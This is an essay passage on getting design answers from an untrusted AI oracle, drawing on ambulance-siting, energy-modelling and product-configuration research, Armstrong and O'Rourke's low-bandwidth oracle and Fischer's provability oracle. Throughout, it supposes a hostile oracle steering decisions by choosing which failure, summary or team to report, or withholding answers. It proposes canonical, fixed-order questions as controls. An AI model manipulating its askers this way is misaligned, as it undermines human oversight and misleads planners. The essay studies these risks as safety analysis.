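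When people ask an answerer to test their design, they supply the idea and the answerer does the tedious checking. People can check {2,5} against the ten-minute rule themselves, but an oracle could help when a test involves more cases than they can try. If the answerer also reports how a design fails, it can sometimes choose which failure to show. For example, if two stretches of road close at once, six of the fifteen possible pairs of closures cut a town off from both stations. The answerer's choice of pair might influence which road the county reinforces, so the county should ask only whether the design passes, or ask for the first failing pair in a fixed order.

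When an answer compares proposals, the checker has to confirm every score, and the answer has to include any ties. The three proposals in the table have total drives of 60, 50 and 50 minutes. None meets the ten-minute rule, and comparing only these three wouldn't show that a total of 40 minutes was possible.

### When the list is too long to read

Thirty independent yes-or-no choices give 1,073,741,824 valid plans. Someone who read one plan a second, without sleeping, would finish the list in 34 years.

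Real designs have constraints that rule out most combinations, sometimes enough that the rest can be listed. *Testing Uniform Random Samplers* (2025) includes a model of JHipster, a tool for building web applications, that has 45 variables and a little over 26,000 valid configurations. Without constraints, 45 yes-or-no choices would give 35 trillion. A program could go through all the valid configurations, but few people would want to read them all. The paper also includes a model of the Linux kernel with more than 6,000 variables.

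Asking for a summary, such as ten representative plans, lets the answerer decide which plans people will consider, even if every plan listed is valid. There are so many ways to choose ten plans from a billion that the choice conveys as much information as about 278 yes-or-no answers.

Energy modellers have this problem even with software they trust. In *Human-in-the-loop MGA to generate energy system design options matching stakeholder needs*, Lombardi and Pfenninger (2024) generated 260 designs for Portugal's energy system, all within 10% of the lowest cost. They point out that modellers can't compute every feasible design, so they have to decide what kind of variety to look for, "despite not knowing which trade-offs matter the most in practice". They propose showing people a first batch, working out which features their favourites share, and searching for more designs like those. This worked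 in a trial with simulated preferences. A hostile answerer, however, could use the first batch to shape what people ask for next.

Some summaries of the set of acceptable answers have a single correct value. One is the number of valid designs, which *Model Counting in Product Configuration* (2010) investigated for a Mercedes-Benz car line. Counting can also show that an option is compatible with 90% of valid cars although only 10% of buyers order it. Another such summary is the range between the least and the most of each component that an acceptable plan can include, which energy modellers calculate. Neumann and Brown also list "must-haves", which every acceptable plan includes, and "must-avoids", which no acceptable plan includes. Finding each end of a range takes a separate model run, which lasted 6.5 hours on average in their European model.

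Lists of must-haves and must-avoids can also be nearly empty. On the ring, every town has a station in one valid placement and lacks one in the other two, so no town is a must-have or a must-avoid. The summary also omits the fact that towns 1 and 4 have stations in the same placement.

### Choosing one feature at a time

The must-haves become more informative once somebody makes a choice. If the council insists on town 3, town 6 becomes a must-have and the other four become must-avoids.

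In programs that let customers put together a computer or a car, the rules and the customer's earlier choices determine exactly which options remain at every step. *Calculating Valid Domains for BDD-Based Interactive Configuration* (Hadzic, Jensen and Andersen, 2007) illustrates this with a T-shirt that comes in four colours, three sizes and two prints. The "Men in Black" print is available only on black shirts, and the "Save the Whales" print is too big for a small shirt, which leaves 11 of the 24 combinations. After each choice, the program shows the options that can still lead to a valid shirt. If a customer picks "small", the only options left are the Men in Black print and the colour black. The customer can reach all 11 shirts and never has to undo a choice.

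An asker could get the same guidance from an untrusted answerer with yes-or-no questions. For each feature, they ask whether some valid plan has option A and whether some valid plan has option B. If only one answer is yes, the plan must use that option, and if both are yes, people choose. Thirty features take at most sixty questions, even if there are a billion valid plans. Christiano's genies would have answered the same kind of question, but his procedure always took the first option that worked instead of letting people choose.

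Users may not want to make thirty decisions. In *How to Complete an Interactive Configuration Process?*, Janota, Botterweck and colleagues (2009) considered what a program should do when a user stops halfway. Filling in the rest arbitrarily would mean deciding for the user. Janota and colleagues prefer a "shopping principle", named after the customer who asks for the groceries they want and doesn't list the ones they don't. The program leaves out any feature the user hasn't asked for, as long as omitting it can't force another feature in. It highlights the remaining choices for the user to make.

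The result is canonical because only one set of features meets that definition. On the ring, the program would leave nothing out, since dropping any town makes some other town necessary. On a design with many optional extras, it could save people a lot of work. But it would leave out the spare pump unless somebody thought to ask for it, as a preference for the shortest plan does.

People also choose inconsistently. *Exploring near-optimal energy systems with stakeholders* describes a trial in Longyearbyen, an Arctic settlement that is moving away from coal. In March 2024, 126 residents, about 5% of the population, used sliders to set the town's investment in wind, solar, imported green fuels, heat storage and hydrogen. As they moved one slider, the program limited the others to what was still feasible, using 56,050 designs computed in advance. The median resident chose a system that cost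 91% more than the cheapest. When residents were asked afterwards how much extra they would accept, the median answer was 15%. Nearly half had named electricity prices as a priority, and the screen marked the cheapest setting on every slider. So people can make the open choices on their own and still end up with a design they wouldn't want to pay for.

### A list written in advance

Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle also leaves much of the design to people, since the asker writes the short list it picks from. People act on the answer, then score the outcome after a set period and reward the oracle. The oracle is supposed to maximize only its reward for the current question, so that it has no reason to pick answers that would raise its rewards on later ones.

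For the ambulances, the list could be the fifteen pairs of towns, with a reward that depends on the next year's response times. If the three valid placements led to equally good response times, the oracle would still be choosing among them, so its answer wouldn't be canonical. But having only fifteen options would limit how much information the answer could convey.

Armstrong and O'Rourke concede that askers who are unsure what is safe may need a far shorter list than they would like, and that the design works best for problems people can split up and verify in stages. In *Contest* (2019), a post offering $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, Armstrong adds that keeping the oracle safe means people can't ask whatever they like or have a long discussion to clarify what they meant.

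The post gives the example of a funder choosing among a million AI safety projects. The funder asks the oracle which team, A, to support and picks another team, B, at random. A year later, the oracle gets its reward if the funder judges that A did better than B. The funder only has to recognise which of the two teams did more good research, without defining good research in advance.

But choosing one name from a list of a million conveys as much information as about 20 yes-or-no answers, which is hardly low bandwidth. The reward also does little to single out the best team. If the teams have a clear ranking, the thousandth best still beats a random opponent about 99.9% of the time, so an oracle with another reason to prefer one of the top thousand would give up at most a tenth of a percentage point of its expected reward. That may not matter to a funder who only wants a good team, but it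 lets a hostile oracle choose freely among a thousand teams.

The funder could get a canonical answer by asking which team scored highest on some measure of last year's work. The checker could confirm the answer immediately, but the funder wants to know about next year's work.

*Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, from June 2020, suggests that people expected to find most of the value in answers that aren't canonical. The best entries for Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, an oracle that earns rewards only when nobody reads its answer, used it to speed up difficult human work. One winning idea was to have it predict the best future posts on a research forum, which would require long, free-text answers.

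### How far short does our plan fall?

Knowing the best achievable value can be useful even when nobody wants the design that achieves it. In *Locating helicopter ambulance bases in Iceland*, Gunnarsson, Björnsdóttir and colleagues (2023) considered 21 airports and airstrips as possible sites. The best pair could reach 97% of emergencies within an hour, but one of the two bases would be at Grímsstaðir, a farm settlement with a very harsh climate and no services nearby. The researchers call a base there infeasible and think the existing one at Reykjavík Airport will almost certainly stay.

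Keeping Reykjavík and adding Akureyri, a town with a hospital, would cover 94.2%. Adding Egilsstaðir instead would cover 88.5%, but would help people in the east who are far from advanced care. Knowing the optimum makes both plans easier to judge. Planners can see that no other pair on the list would improve on the Akureyri plan by more than about three percentage points, and how much coverage they would give up by choosing Egilsstaðir to be fairer to the east.

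Norway has more room for improvement. *The impact of concurrency conflicts on optimal location of air ambulance bases* (Røislien, van den Berg and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the country's 14 ambulance helicopters can reach 73.6% of incidents within 30 minutes if they are always available. In the best possible locations, 14 helicopters could reach 91.9%, and 13 could reach 89.8%. Yet the existing bases easily meet the official standard, which requires that a doctor be able to reach 90% of the population within 45 minutes; they reach 96.9%. Someone who asked an oracle only whether the current plan met the standard would get a truthful yes, but wouldn't learn that moving the bases could bring many more incidents within 30 minutes' reach.

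A known optimum can also show that planners chose well. *Improving ambulance coverage in a mixed urban-rural region in Norway* found that four of the five road-ambulance bases in the Vestfold region were well placed. Moving the fifth and slightly adjusting the others would increase coverage by at most four percentage points.

These researchers used ordinary software they had no reason to distrust, so their results show how useful a known optimum is, but not whether an oracle could safely supply it. An untrusted oracle's answer would also need a proof that no other answer is better. There are only 210 pairs of Icelandic sites, so a trusted program could try them all. With many more sites and bases, the proof could take more work than any other step.

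Knowing the number may also tempt people to try to reach it. If the only design that reaches the optimum has a hidden danger, engineers who insist on the last percentage point will eventually find that design themselves.

### Can fixed answers add up to a design?

Fischer had more ambitious uses in mind in the 2022 proposal to make an AI prove that its answer comes first. The aim was a "pivotal act", a step drastic enough to prevent a catastrophe caused by other AI systems. Fischer listed possible uses and judged each one separately:

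| Use | Could the oracle do it? | Would that be pivotal? |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems, designing software and hardware to a specification, finding security flaws, breaking codes | Pretty clearly | Probably not |
| Designing nanotechnology | Unclear | Clearly |
| Making AI more capable | Probably | No |
| Making AI easier to interpret | Unclear | Maybe |

The uses in the top row could bring in a lot of money and power. For nanotechnology, someone would first have to write a mathematical specification of the device and of how to make it, and Fischer didn't claim to know how hard that would be. The interpretability idea was to search for well-performing AI systems among programs simple or modular enough for people to understand. The oracle wouldn't have chosen the resulting system for its hidden flaws, but Fischer warned that the system could still be unsafe for all the usual reasons.

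A commenter doubted that any of this would be much use, because if the box reports only that a nanotechnology design exists, people may be no closer to finding one. Fischer replied that yes-or-no answers can narrow down a design piece by piece until it is complete.

That is true, but it changes who makes the choices. A one-megabyte design file has eight million bits, so it takes at least eight million questions if each one settles a single bit. Software could ask them all. People could decide whether a clinic has one waiting room or two, but they have no basis for preferring a 0 to a 1 in the middle of a circuit layout, so a fixed tie-break rule would have to settle almost all of the bits. The asker would get a canonical design, but people would have chosen only some of its features. The rest would come from the rule, including any flaws it happens to produce.

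The other doubt is about formulating the questions. In the dialogue about the provability oracle, Bob thinks most of the work is in thinking up the theorems. Fischer likewise says the main obstacle is that the questions that matter lack mathematical definitions. Fischer also thinks the oracle's freedom to withhold answers could be fatal to the scheme.

A series of fixed answers probably works best when people know the parts but find it hard to fit them together, as with a network of ambulance bases or a timetable. They can name the features they care about, and the oracle can report which combinations are possible and how good the best one is. This approach is less promising when the value lies in an idea nobody has had, because somebody has to think of a feature before asking whether a plan can include it. The piece-by-piece procedure could still produce an invention, but it would do so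 reliably only if the specification ruled out every ordinary design.
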